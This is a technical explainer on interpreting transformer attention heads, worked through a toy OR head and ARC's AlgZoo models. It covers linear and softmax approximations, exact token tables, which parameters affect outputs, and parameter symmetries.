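Theoretical work often uses linear attention because it is easier to analyse. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, gives each layer two merged matrices, with products of the input tokens between them. The two matrices cannot be merged into one because those products change with every prompt.

The matrix $X^\top X / n$ equals $S + m^\top m$, where $S$ is the covariance of the token vectors and $m$ is their mean. If the mean is zero, a linear head therefore applies exactly the QKVO product, divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$. Otherwise, the $m^\top m$ term can be large enough to hide everything of interest, as it does in the example head.

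Its token vectors make $X^\top X$ the same for all four inputs. Each bit is $1$ or $-1$ in the first coordinate, and the square is 1 either way, so

$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With softmax removed, the scores times the values at "=" always add up to $6 + 6 - 1.5 = 10.5$, or 3.5 after dividing by the three tokens. Changing a bit from 0 to 1 reverses the sign of both its score and its value, so their product stays the same. The head therefore gives the same output at "=" for "0 0 =" and "1 1 =".

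### Expanding softmax around uniform attention

Softmax attention has its own linear approximation, which works when the scores are close together. If all scores are equal, every token gets a weight of $1/n$. Small differences change the weights a little, and to first order

$$a_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + s_{ij} - \bar{s}_i\right)$$

where $\bar{s}_i$ is the mean of the scores in row $i$. This comes from replacing $e^{s}$ with $1 + s$ and keeping only the terms without squares. The weights still add up to 1, because the differences from the mean add up to zero.

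Putting these weights into the head's formula gives two terms. The 1 in the bracket produces the mean of the tokens. The rest produces a sum of token vectors, each multiplied by how far its score lies from the mean score. Since scores are linear in the token vectors, that sum is $x_i\,W_QW_K^\top S/\sqrt{d_h}$. Together,

$$\text{head}(X)_i \approx \left(m + \frac{x_i\,W_QW_K^\top S}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) W_VW_O$$

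Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025) prove an equivalent expansion in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* by shrinking the QK matrix by a factor $\epsilon$ and enlarging the OV matrix by $1/\epsilon$. The error goes to zero as $\epsilon$ does. The QKVO product is the part of the head's output that depends on the query. The head writes the mean term regardless of the query, so a description that leaves it out is incomplete even when the scores are tiny.

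The approximation is safe when the scores within a row differ by much less than 1. The mean term matters more as the scores shrink, because the query-dependent part shrinks while the mean stays the same. Smart and colleagues can ignore the mean term only because their tokens have an expected value of zero, so the mean of a long context is close to zero. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) gives the same two conditions, small scores and centred token embeddings, for a softmax model to match a linear one.

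The match does not necessarily hold at other context lengths. The linear models in that paper learn the factor $1/n$ as part of their weights, whereas softmax divides by the right amount for any length. After training on contexts of 40 examples, the multi-head softmax models worked on longer inputs, but the linear model did not.

Softmax attention can also closely approximate linear attention. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026) does this with two softmax layers followed by feed-forward layers. The first softmax layer's query and key matrices are zero, so it attends uniformly and gives every position a multiple of the tokens' mean.

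The plain QKVO product is the special case in which $S$ is the identity matrix. This requires the coordinates of the token vectors to be uncorrelated across the context, each with variance 1. The covariance of $n$ tokens has rank at most $n - 1$, so for a residual stream of width 768, the size in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, $S$ can be the identity only if the context has at least 769 tokens.

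### Long contexts of Gaussian tokens

The same formula can hold exactly, without any limit on the size of the scores. Boursier and Boyer use a lemma by Castin and colleagues about an infinitely long context whose token vectors are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and covariance $S$. In that case the softmax head's output is exactly

$$\left(m + \frac{x\,W_QW_K^\top S}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) W_VW_O$$

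(Their head omits the factor $\sqrt{d_h}$, which one can absorb into the query matrix.) The reason is a special property of the Gaussian. Multiplying a Gaussian density by the exponential of a linear function, and rescaling the result to integrate to 1, gives another Gaussian with the same covariance and a shifted mean. Attention multiplies the density at each token vector by the exponential of its score, which is linear in that vector. This shifts the mean by $x\,W_QW_K^\top S/\sqrt{d_h}$, and the head outputs the new mean multiplied by $W_VW_O$.

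Real contexts are finite. For tokens whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, Boursier and Boyer bound the average squared distance between a head's output and its infinite-context limit by

$$c_1\,\sigma^6\,\frac{\ln n}{n^{\,c_2/\sigma^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how widely the tokens spread, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the weights and on $d$. The bound falls as the context grows, but slowly if the tokens are spread out. Large scores make the problem easy to see. They shift the mean far into the tail of the distribution, where a finite context may contain no tokens at all, and a head can only average the values it actually has. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) likewise finds that the match with linear attention needs a context much longer than $d$, and fails if the two grow in proportion.

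Smart and colleagues trained a head to remove noise from a token, and it comes close to these conditions. For each prompt, they drew 500 clean tokens from a random 8-dimensional subspace of a 16-dimensional space, and added noise to one more token from the same subspace. The best possible estimate projects the noisy token onto the subspace and multiplies the result by $2/3$. After training, the merged QK and OV matrices were nearly multiples of the identity, with factors of about 0.194 and 1.607, and the softmax head performed about as well as a linear one.

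The plain QKVO product of this head is roughly 0.31 times the identity. Judging by this product alone, the head seems to only shrink its input. The subspace appears only in $S$, which is about 2 inside the subspace and 0 outside it. Including $S$ gives a projection onto the subspace multiplied by about 0.62, close to the optimal $2/3$.

Smart and colleagues use the expansion for small scores to explain the similarity to linear attention. But with the variances they chose, a typical query's scores have a standard deviation of about 1.3, which is too large for a first-order expansion to be accurate in general. The Gaussian tokens and the long context probably explain more of the similarity.

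Language is much further from these conditions. Its tokens come from a finite vocabulary and depend on one another, and Boursier and Boyer acknowledge that readers might doubt the assumption of independence. A longer context does not make the formula accurate if the distribution has the wrong shape. For the example head, if the input has an extremely long run of equally many 0s and 1s before the "=", the formula predicts an output of 6 in the first coordinate. The true output approaches $2\tanh(3) \approx 1.99$ and cannot exceed 2, the largest value any token has.

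### The approximations on the example head

With the usual two input bits, the example head has three tokens to attend to and scores that differ by 6. The table compares the first coordinate of its output at "=" with each approximation. The input "0 1 =" gives the same results as "1 0 =".

| Input | Plain QKVO | Softmax removed, averaged | Mean term only | First-order expansion | True output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
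| 0 0 = | 4.50 | 3.50 | −1.17 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| 1 0 = | 4.50 | 3.50 | 0.17 | 3.83 | 1.99 |
| 1 1 = | 4.50 | 3.50 | 1.50 | 3.50 | 2.00 |

The plain product is

$$W_QW_K^\top W_VW_O = \begin{pmatrix} 15 & -60 \\ 4.5 & -18 \end{pmatrix}$$

A query from "=" uses the bottom row, and the answer depends on the first column, so the relevant entry is 4.5. That entry contains no information about the bits, and reading it as an output would imply that the answer is always 1.

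The entry can also change when the head's behavior does not. Suppose the vector for "=" were $(0, 10)$ and the second entries of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ were divided by 10 to compensate. Every query, key, value and answer would stay the same, but the entry would fall from 4.5 to about 0.60. Multiplying the product by the new "=" vector would not restore the old result, because the output for "=" would rise from 4.5 to about 5.99. The product with $S$ does not have this problem, because the covariance changes with the token vectors and cancels the effect.

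The expansion can be checked by hand for "1 0 =". The mean token is $(0, 1/3)$, and the covariance $S$ is diagonal with entries $2/3$ and $2/9$. Multiplying the bottom row of $W_{QK}$, $(3, -3)$, by $S$ gives $(2, -2/3)$. Multiplying that by the first column of $W_{OV}$, $(2, 0.5)^\top$, gives $3.67$, and the mean term adds $0.17$. The total is $3.83$, nearly twice the true output.

Unlike softmax, the first-order expansion does not saturate, so it can give attention weights below 0 or above 1. For "1 0 =", it gives 1.67, −0.33 and −0.33. An approximate output larger than every value in the context is a sign that the scores are too far apart for the expansion to be accurate. If we divide $W_Q$ by 10, the scores differ by only 0.6 and the approximation becomes good. It gives 0.53 for "1 0 =", where the true output is 0.56, and 1.70 for "1 1 =", where the true output is 1.68.

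The expansion gets every sign right, and therefore every answer, but this is weak evidence that it describes how the original head works. The mean term alone also gets every sign right, and it does not use the query or key weights. The sizes are a better test, and the expansion gets them wrong. It even puts "1 0 =" above "1 1 =", which is the wrong order.

### An exact table for a fixed final token

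Small models that answer a question usually give the answer at a fixed marker such as "=". The query is then always the same, which allows an exact and readable description of the head that includes softmax.

*Contribution Weights* (2026) writes the output of an attention layer as a weighted sum of projected value vectors, $x_jW_VW_O$. For a fixed final token $x_*$, each token $t$ in the vocabulary, with embedding $e_t$, therefore needs only a score and an output value:

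$$c_t = \frac{x_*\,W_QW_K^\top\,e_t^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad u_t = e_t\,W_VW_O\,w$$

Here $w$ is the column of the unembedding that reads the answer. If token $t$ occurs $n_t$ times in the input, the head contributes

$$y = \frac{\sum_t n_t\,e^{c_t}\,u_t}{\sum_t n_t\,e^{c_t}}$$

to the output score. The two numbers come from the QK and OV matrices separately, and softmax combines them only after the input has supplied the counts. For the example head, the table is

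| Token | Score from "=" | Weight relative to "0" | Output value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "0" | −3 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| "1" | 3 | 403.4 | 2 | 806.9 |
| "=" | −3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The third column divides every $e^{c_t}$ by the weight of "0", which changes nothing because the factor cancels in the fraction.

The last column shows how the model computes OR. The denominator of $y$ is always positive, so the answer depends only on the sign of the numerator. Each "0" adds −2 to the numerator, each "1" adds 806.9, and the "=" adds 0.5. With two 0s, the numerator is −3.5, so the answer is 0. With at least one 1, it is at least 805.4, so the answer is 1. Dividing the numerator by the total weight gives the exact output, for example $805.4/405.4 \approx 1.99$ for "1 0 =".

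We can also use the table to predict what the head does on inputs longer than those it was built for. A single 1 outweighs up to 403 zeros, so the head computes OR correctly for up to 404 bits. With one 1 among 405 bits, the total is −0.6 and the answer is wrong. Uniform attention, which gives every token a weight of 1, also gets the four original inputs right. For example, "1 0 =" totals $2 - 2 + 0.5 = 0.5$. But it fails with only three bits, because "1 0 0 =" totals −1.5.

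A model with more output scores needs a column of output values for each score. If the model adds position vectors to its embeddings, the table needs a row for each combination of token and position. Later layers of a deep model have no fixed list of vectors to put in the rows. One can still calculate a score and an output value for each position in a particular run, but these describe the head only on that run's input.

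## Which parameters lie on the computational path?

Six of the example head's eight weights lie on the computational path: the second query weight, both key weights, both value weights and the first output weight. The exact table for a fixed final token needed only these six. The other two, the 5 in $W_Q$ and the −4 in $W_O$, could take any values without changing an answer.

A parameter is on the computational path if some change to its value would change the output we read on at least one permitted input. Whether a weight is on the path therefore depends on which inputs we permit and which output we read. The definition doesn't cover the size of a parameter's effect, which we measure by ablation. Several parameters on the path may together have the same effect as a single parameter.

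### Tracing backwards from the answer

We find the parameters on the path by starting from the number that gives the answer and tracing back through everything it depends on. Any parameter we never reach is off the path.

In the example head, the answer depends on the first coordinate of the residual stream at "=". That coordinate is the token's first coordinate, which is 0, plus the first coordinate of the head's output. The output is the average value multiplied by $W_O = (1, -4)$, so its first coordinate uses only the 1. The −4 affects only the second coordinate, which no later step uses, so it is off the computational path.

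The average value depends on the three tokens' values and on the attention weights at "=". The bits' values use the first value weight, and the value of "=" uses the second, so both weights are on the computational path. The attention weights depend on three keys and one query. Both key weights are on the path for the same reason as the value weights. The query at "=" is $0 \cdot 5 + 1 \cdot 1.5$, so the 5 has no effect on it. The 5 does affect the queries at the two bits, but those queries affect only the outputs at the bits' own positions, which a one-layer model never uses.

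The trace can be written as a formula. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the two entries of $W_Q$, with $k$, $v$ and $o$ for the other matrices, and let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the input bits written as −1 or 1. The first coordinate at "=" is

$$y = o_1\,\frac{v_1\left(b_1e^{q_2k_1b_1} + b_2e^{q_2k_1b_2}\right) + v_2\,e^{q_2k_2}}{e^{q_2k_1b_1} + e^{q_2k_1b_2} + e^{q_2k_2}}$$

Neither $q_1$ nor $o_2$ appears in it, so neither affects the output for any of the four inputs, whatever values the eight weights have.

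The other six parameters appear in the formula, and each can change the final answer as well as the score. Reversing the sign of $q_2$, $k_1$, $v_1$ or $o_1$ gives the wrong answer for "1 0 =". Changing $k_2$ from −2 to 0, or $v_2$ from 0.5 to 5, gives the wrong answer for "0 0 =".

A parameter can be connected to the output without affecting it. A key bias, for example, adds the same amount to all of a query's attention scores, so it cancels in the softmax. Tracing the connections in a diagram of the network would still put the key bias on the path, and algebra is needed to rule it out. Parameters that the trace leaves out cannot affect the output, but those it keeps need this second check.

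The result also depends on the first entry of the vector for "=" being exactly zero. If that vector were $(0.1, 1)$, the query would be $0.1 \cdot 5 + 1.5 = 2$, and the 5 would be on the path. The 5 would also be on the path if we allowed inputs that end in a bit.

### The largest entries of the composed matrices

The two unused weights produce the largest entries of both composed matrices:

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & -10 \\ 3 & -3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -8 \\ 0.5 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

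The top row of $W_{QK}$ is 5 times the key weights, and the second column of $W_{OV}$ is −4 times the value weights. A heat map of either matrix would highlight the 10s or the −8, even though these entries don't affect the output.

Summary measures have the same problem. The top row accounts for 92% of the sum of squared entries in $W_{QK}$, and the second column for 94% of the sum in $W_{OV}$. If we set both unused weights to zero, the singular value of $W_{QK}$ falls from 14.8 to 4.2 and that of $W_{OV}$ from 8.5 to 2.1, but every answer stays the same. Multiplying by the token vectors does not remove the problem on the query side. In the token table for $W_{QK}$, the rows for "0" and "1", which contain the entries of ±10, describe queries that a one-layer model never uses. It is therefore safer to trace the path and blank out the unused rows and columns before plotting.

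### Gradients and random replacements

Most networks are too large to write out as a formula, but a program can run two tests of whether a parameter affects the output, and they prove different things. One calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as the parameter changes slightly. The other replaces the parameter with a random value and runs the network again.

| Check | Proves that a parameter is used if | Proves that it is unused if |
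|---|---|---|
| Tracing and algebra | the simplified formula varies with it | it does not appear in the formula |
| Gradient | the gradient is nonzero on any permitted input | (a zero gradient is not enough by itself) |
| Random replacement | the output changes on any permitted input | the output stays exactly the same on every permitted input, in a network without sharp bends |

For the example head, the gradients of the first coordinate at "=" are as follows. The input "0 1 =" gives the same values as "1 0 =".

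| Weight | 0 0 = | 1 0 = | 1 1 = |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q_1 = 5$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $q_2 = 1.5$ | 0 | 0.054 | 0.0074 |
| $k_1 = 2$ | 0.833 | 0.035 | 0.0028 |
| $k_2 = -2$ | 0.833 | −0.0055 | −0.0028 |
| $v_1 = 2$ | −0.667 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| $v_2 = 0.5$ | 0.333 | 0.0025 | 0.0012 |
| $o_1 = 1$ | −1.167 | 1.986 | 1.998 |
| $o_2 = -4$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are gradients of the score rather than the answer, because the answer jumps between 0 and 1 at a threshold and so has zero gradient almost everywhere for every weight. The training loss is also a poor choice, because its gradient is close to zero for all parameters when the model gives the right answer with high confidence.

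The query weight 1.5 has a gradient of exactly zero on "0 0 =" because all three keys are −2, which makes the scores equal whatever the query is. Testing only this input would wrongly suggest that the weight is unused. Replacing it with random values would not reveal the mistake, since no value changes the output on this input.

Larger models have the same difficulty with samples. If a token never occurs in the sample, its row of the embedding table has a zero gradient on every text, even though the token may be a permitted input. Similarly, the vector for the tenth position has a zero gradient if every text in the sample has nine tokens or fewer.

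A saturated softmax is another cause. When one score is far above the others, the remaining attention weights are nearly zero, and so are the gradients that pass through them. The table shows this for $v_2$, whose gradient is 0.333 when "=" receives a third of the attention and 0.0012 when it receives almost none.

In a more extreme case, the gradient can be zero on every permitted input even though the parameter matters. Suppose $k_2$ were −100. The score for "=" would be −150, at least 147 below the highest score, and its attention weight would be at most about $10^{-64}$. Single-precision arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers below about $10^{-45}$, so a program using it would round the weight to zero. The calculated gradients of $k_2$ and $v_2$ would then be zero on all four inputs. Replacing $k_2$ with a random number between −1 and 1 would change the output, showing that $k_2$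 matters. Replacing $v_2$ alone would not change the output, because the program multiplies it by zero. $v_2$ is still on the path according to the formula, but its effect would be far too small to measure.

Random replacement is a stronger test because the change need not be small. An attention-only transformer computes its output with products, exponentials and divisions by positive numbers. As a function of one weight, the output is either constant or returns to its original value only at isolated points. A random number from a continuous range has zero probability of landing on one of those points. So in exact arithmetic, one random replacement that leaves the output unchanged on every permitted input is enough, with probability 1, to show that the weight is unused. In practice, a program has to allow for rounding. For instance, a new key bias may change the last digits of the scores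 even though its true effect is zero.

The argument fails for networks with sharp bends, such as those whose feed-forward layers replace negative numbers with zero. Such a unit might stay at zero for every bias below 3. If its bias is −10 and all the random replacements fall below 3, none of them changes the output, even though a bias of 5 would.

Replacing parameters one at a time can also make them look unused when they aren't. If the first output weight $o_1$ were zero, nothing the head computed could reach the answer, so replacing any single query, key or value weight would have no effect. But those weights could affect the answer if $o_1$ changed too. To show that a group of parameters is unused, we should replace all of them together. In the example head, replacing $q_1$ and $o_2$ together doesn't change the answer.

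### What training does to unused weights

Training starts from random weights and repeatedly moves each one against its gradient. If a weight has no effect on the output used in the loss, its gradient is zero on every example and it never moves. Momentum does not change this, because an average of zeros is zero. Adam, a common training method, divides each weight's average gradient by a measure of its recent size plus a small constant, so its update is also zero. An unused weight therefore keeps its random initial value, which a reader can easily mistake for something the model learned.

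Many training methods include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, an unused weight that starts at $w_0$ reaches

$$w_t = w_0\,(1 - \eta\lambda)^t$$

after $t$ steps. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, it falls to 37% of its initial value after 10,000 steps and to 0.7% after 50,000. A different version of weight decay adds a penalty to the loss. Combined with Adam, this shrinks unused weights much faster at first, by about $\eta$ per step, because Adam rescales the small gradient of the penalty.

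If the initial weights are available, comparing them with the final ones gives another check. Unused weights stay the same without decay, and all shrink by the same factor with the first kind of decay. But the comparison only covers inputs that occurred in training. An embedding row for a token that never occurred there also stays at its initial value, yet it affects the output as soon as someone uses the token. The token's unembedding column does change, because in a language model it produces one of the scores that compete for probability, and training pushes that score down even if the token is never the right answer.

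The example head probably exaggerates how large unused weights are. Initial weights are usually small, and weight decay shrinks them further, so a trained head is unlikely to have an unused weight of 5 next to a used weight of 1.5. Leftover initial values usually look like noise mixed in with what the model has learned.

### Unused directions

In a trained model, this noise rarely sits in separate entries. The two unused weights of the example head are easy to find only because each coordinate has an assigned meaning. Suppose we rotate its residual stream by 45 degrees, together with the matrices that use it. The vector for "=" becomes $(-0.71, 0.71)$, and the query and output weights become

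$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 2.47 \\ 4.60 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 3.54 & -2.12 \end{pmatrix}$$

Changing either query weight now changes the query at "=", and changing either output weight changes the answer's score. All eight weights are on the path, although the head does exactly what it did before. The weights now have an unused direction instead of an unused weight. Adding the same amount to both query weights has no effect, because the two resulting changes to the query cancel.

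The gradient of the query matrix shows which directions training can change. In row-vector form, it is a sum over positions:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial W_Q} = \sum_i x_i^\top\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial q_i}$$

In a one-layer model, only the query at the last position affects the output, so only one term of the sum is nonzero. If the input always ends in the same marker, with a fixed vector $x_*$, every gradient is $x_*^\top$ times a row of $d_h$ numbers. In the original example, $x_* = (0, 1)$, so the gradient of the top entry is always zero.

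A trained marker usually has no zeros in its vector. With $d = 64$ and $d_h = 16$, for example, all 1,024 query weights would then be on the path. But plain gradient descent could change the matrix in only 16 independent directions, leaving it at its random initialization in all the others. Adam rescales every entry separately, so its updates also spread into directions that do not affect the output. With either optimizer, a visible pattern in $W_Q$ may not influence the answer, even when every entry passes the gradient test.

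### A second layer and normalisation

Adding a second attention layer to the example head puts both unused weights, the 5 and the −4, on the computational path. The second layer at "=" can attend to the bits' positions, so the first layer's outputs there now matter, and those outputs depend on queries that use the 5. The second layer can also read the second coordinate, which the −4 writes to.

A very simple second head is enough to show this. Let its query weights be zero, so that it attends equally to all three positions, with $W_V = (0, 1)^\top$ and $W_O = (1, 0)$. It averages the second coordinates and adds the result to the first coordinate at "=". (This head doesn't help with OR, but it makes the effect easy to calculate.) The first layer uses the usual mask. For the input "1 0 =", the second coordinates after the first layer and the final first coordinate at "=" are:

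| First layer | At "1" | At "0" | At "=" | Final first coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | −8 | 8 | −6.95 | −0.33 |
| 5 replaced by 0 | −8 | 0 | −6.95 | −3.00 |
| −4 replaced by 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.32 |

Replacing the 5 changes only what the first layer writes at the second token. The mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so it gives itself all the attention whatever its query is.

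The second layer's second output weight is also unused, because it writes to the second coordinate at "=" and no later layer reads that coordinate. Unused output weights or directions often occur in the last layer of a network, because only the unembedding comes after it.

Layer normalisation before the answer would also put the −4 on the computational path, even with a single layer, because the mean it subtracts depends on both coordinates. The answers would stay correct with the original weights, but changing the −4 to 4 would make the answer to "1 0 =" wrong, because the residual stream would hold $(1.99, 8.95)$ and subtracting the mean would make the first coordinate negative.

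### The AlgZoo transformers

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies AI alignment, has published trained models small enough to analyse in this way. The models in ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) have 8 to 1,408 parameters and are either transformers or recurrent networks (which process a sequence one item at a time). ARC trained them on four families of simple algorithmic tasks and offers them as test cases for complete explanations.

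ARC's article works through only the recurrent networks. docs.rs' *candle-mi 0.1.9*, the source code of a separate Rust library, describes the transformers more fully. The library loads the AlgZoo models and cites ARC's architecture file. In this code, the model adds a position vector to each token embedding, then applies attention layers with one head each and adds each layer's output to the residual stream. It has no feed-forward layers or normalisation. It also has no causal mask, so every position attends to every other. The model applies the unembedding only at the last position.

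This account of the architecture is second-hand, but the library's developers tested it. They report that, on a transformer with 176 parameters, their version matches reference outputs from PyTorch, the software library whose file format ARC uses, to within 0.01. They attribute this loose tolerance to the large output scores. A mask wrongly omitted from the first layer would probably have caused a mismatch. A mask in the last layer would make no difference, because the last position can see the whole input either way.

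The 176-parameter model has width 4 and takes four tokens. The docs.rs page for *candle-mi 0.1.8*, an earlier release, gives two attention layers as the default and counts the parameters as follows.

| Part | Shape | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 4 × 4 | 16 |
| Position vectors | 4 × 4 | 16 |
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$, $W_O$ in two layers | eight matrices, each 4 × 4 | 128 |
| Unembedding | 4 × 4 | 16 |
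| Total | | 176 |

For width $d$ and length $n$, the total is $3nd + 8d^2$. There are no biases, and the head dimension equals the width.

The model's task is to find the longest cycle of a function on the numbers 0 to 3. The input lists where each number goes. For example, "1 2 0 3" sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 back to 0, and 3 to itself, so the longest cycle has length 3. The input has no final marker like "=", so the last token is part of the problem and can be any of the four numbers.

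To trace the path, we start with the output scores. These depend on the last position after the second layer:

$$\text{scores} = \Big(x_4 + \sum_{j=1}^{4} a_{4j}\,x_j\,W_VW_O\Big)W_U$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_4$ are the vectors at each position after the first layer, and the other matrices belong to the second layer. Only the attention weights of position 4 appear, so the second layer uses only one of its four queries. The other three queries determine 12 of the 16 weights in its attention map, none of which affect the answer. Three-quarters of an attention plot of this layer would be irrelevant, for the same reason that the top row of the example's $W_{QK}$ is irrelevant.

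However, dropping three queries doesn't remove any query weights. The same $W_Q$ computes the query at every position, and the last query uses all 16 of its entries unless some coordinate of $x_4$ is zero on every input, which is unlikely because $x_4$ contains a token embedding, a position vector and the first layer's output. The second layer also needs keys and values from all four positions, so the first layer's queries at all four positions are in use. The unembedding uses every coordinate, and every token and position occurs. All 176 parameters are therefore on the path, unless training has left some weight at exactly zero or an exact cancellation occurs.

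The permitted inputs are less clear, because the comments in the task file of docs.rs' *candle-mi 0.1.9* describe the input both as a permutation, in which each number appears exactly once, and as a function, in which numbers can repeat. There are 24 permutations of four numbers but 256 functions. The file's code for the correct answer works only for permutations. For "1 1 2 3", it follows 0 to 1 and then 1 to itself, and returns a length of 2, although the longest cycle has length 1. The difference does not matter here, because every number can occur at every position in both sets. Both sets are also small enough to test every input.

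At larger widths, this architecture does have unused directions. With width 8 and length 4, the formula gives 608 parameters. The unembedding produces only four scores, so at least four of the eight directions in the final residual stream, and anything the second layer writes in them, have no effect on the output. ARC used a small amount of weight decay in training, so the corresponding parts of $W_O$ would tend to shrink from their initial values. Each entry of $W_O$ would almost certainly still be on the path, though, because there is no reason to expect training to align the unused directions with single coordinates.

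## How many independent numbers do the used parameters hold?

The six used weights of the example head hold only four independent numbers: 3, −3, 2 and 0.5. Only the QK and OV products affect what a head does, so counting its parameters overstates how much there is to explain.

### The freedom within each pair of matrices

Take any invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrix $R$. If we replace $W_Q$ with $W_QR$ and $W_K$ with $W_K(R^{-1})^\top$, the QK matrix stays the same:

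$$(W_QR)\,(R^{-1}W_K^\top) = W_QW_K^\top$$

Similarly, inserting any invertible matrix $T$ and its inverse between the value and output matrices leaves their product unchanged: $(W_VT)(T^{-1}W_O) = W_VW_O$. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) notes that this freedom does not depend on normalisation or skip connections, the additions that carry the residual stream past each layer.

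With $d_h = 1$, $R$ is a single number. Rescaling the example head by $R = 10$ gives $W_Q = (50, 15)^\top$ and $W_K = (0.2, -0.2)^\top$.

With more dimensions, $R$ can also mix coordinates. Suppose a query is $(p, q)$ and a key is $(r, s)$, so the score is $pr + qs$. One choice of $R$ turns the query into $(p,\ p+q)$ and the key into $(r-s,\ s)$. The score is still $p(r-s) + (p+q)s = pr + qs$. If $p$ measured whether a word is a verb and $q$ whether it is plural, the second query coordinate would now mix the two. A label for a single query coordinate is therefore true only for one choice of $R$.

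Gradients also depend on this choice. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that rescaling a head changes its query and key gradients in opposite directions, so a ranking of heads by gradient size can change even though the function stays the same. On the input "1 0 =", the gradient is 0.054 for the example head's query weight of 1.5 and 0.035 for its first key weight. After the rescaling by 10, the gradients are 0.0054 and 0.35, so the key weight looks far more important.

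### Counting independent numbers

We can count what remains by using up the freedom. If the first $d_h$ rows of $W_Q$ form an invertible block, we can choose $R$ as the inverse of that block, which turns it into the identity matrix. The other $dd_h - d_h^2$ entries of $W_Q$ and all $dd_h$ entries of $W_K$ are still free, so the pair holds

$$2dd_h - d_h^2$$

independent numbers. The value and output matrices hold the same number.

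| Head | $d$ | $d_h$ | Parameters per pair | Independent numbers per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example head | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Original transformer | 512 | 64 | 65,536 | 61,440 |
| AlgZoo, 176 parameters | 4 | 4 | 32 | 16 |

Few of the parameters are redundant when the head dimension is much smaller than the width, but half are redundant when the two are equal, as in ARC's AlgZoo models.

The table counts every weight, including unused ones. Of its query weights, the example head uses only the second, along with two key weights. Multiplying the query weight by a nonzero constant and dividing both key weights by it leaves their products unchanged, so these three weights hold two independent numbers, $1.5 \cdot 2 = 3$ and $1.5 \cdot (-2) = -3$. The two value weights and the used output weight hold another two, $2 \cdot 1 = 2$ and $0.5 \cdot 1 = 0.5$. These four numbers are the bottom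 row of the QK matrix and the first column of the OV matrix.

Rotary position encoding leaves much less freedom between queries and keys, because a matrix inserted between them has to commute with the rotation $R_{j-i}$ for every distance $j-i$. If each pair of coordinates rotates at a different speed, the only such matrices rotate and scale each pair separately. They have $d_h$ free numbers instead of $d_h^2$, or 64 instead of 4,096 when $d_h = 64$. Each pair of query coordinates then has a partly fixed meaning, because it is tied to one speed. The freedom between the value and output matrices is unchanged.

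### Whether other freedoms exist

The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) notes that a layer with several heads also computes the same function when its heads are reordered. Twelve heads can be ordered in about 479 million ways. Reordering does not reduce the count of independent numbers, though, because it is a discrete change.

*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) shows that the two inserted matrices per head account for all the continuous ways to change an attention layer's parameters without changing its output. The result assumes that the matrices have full rank, that every head has a different QK matrix, and that inputs can be any vectors in sequences of any length. If two heads had the same QK matrix, they would have identical attention weights, and only the sum of their OV matrices would affect the output.

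*Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) conjectures that with several layers, the function still determines the composed matrices for almost all weights. *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) proves this for softmax attention with one head per layer and no mask or skip connections. In that case, the function determines each layer's QK matrix, expressed in the coordinates of the original input, and the product of all the value maps. One exception is when a layer's QK matrix is zero. That layer writes the same average at every position, so later layers average identical vectors and their QK matrices don't affect the output.

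A complete model has redundant parameters beyond those within its separate heads. The AlgZoo transformer with 176 parameters has no normalisation, so we can multiply every vector in its residual stream by any invertible $4 \times 4$ matrix and adjust the weights to compensate. This makes 16 parameters redundant, in addition to the 64 redundant numbers in its four matrix pairs. We can also add one vector to every token embedding and subtract it from every position vector, which makes another 4 redundant and leaves at most 92 independent numbers.

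### What the outputs can determine

Real tasks allow only certain inputs, which may be too few to determine even the independent numbers. The example head has four inputs, but "0 1 =" and "1 0 =" give the same output. That leaves three distinct outputs to determine four numbers, so infinitely many heads match those outputs exactly. Here is one such head, with its numbers rounded to four decimal places.

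| | Original head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| Score from "=" to "1" | 3 | 3.1435 |
| Score from "=" to "=" | −3 | −2.4504 |
| Output value of "1" | 2 | 2.0025 |
| Output value of "=" | 0.5 | −0.3309 |
| Output for "0 0 =" | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| Output for "1 0 =" | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Output for "1 1 =" | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In both heads, the score and output value of "0" are the negatives of those for "1". Even the sign of what "=" contributes differs between the two heads, and we couldn't tell which sign is right from the four permitted inputs, however precisely we measured the outputs. If we also allowed "=" with no bits before it, the heads would output 0.5 and −0.33, and this fourth measurement would determine all four numbers.

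The same problem can occur in the AlgZoo model. If the only permitted inputs are the 24 permutations, they provide 72 independent differences between output scores. Because only these differences count, the unembedding has another 4 redundant parameters. That leaves up to 88 independent numbers, which is too many for the 72 differences to determine.

For larger models, a program can estimate the count by building a table of gradients, with a row for every parameter and a column for every output, and finding the table's rank. For the example head, the rank is 3 on the four permitted inputs and 4 if we add "=" on its own as an input.

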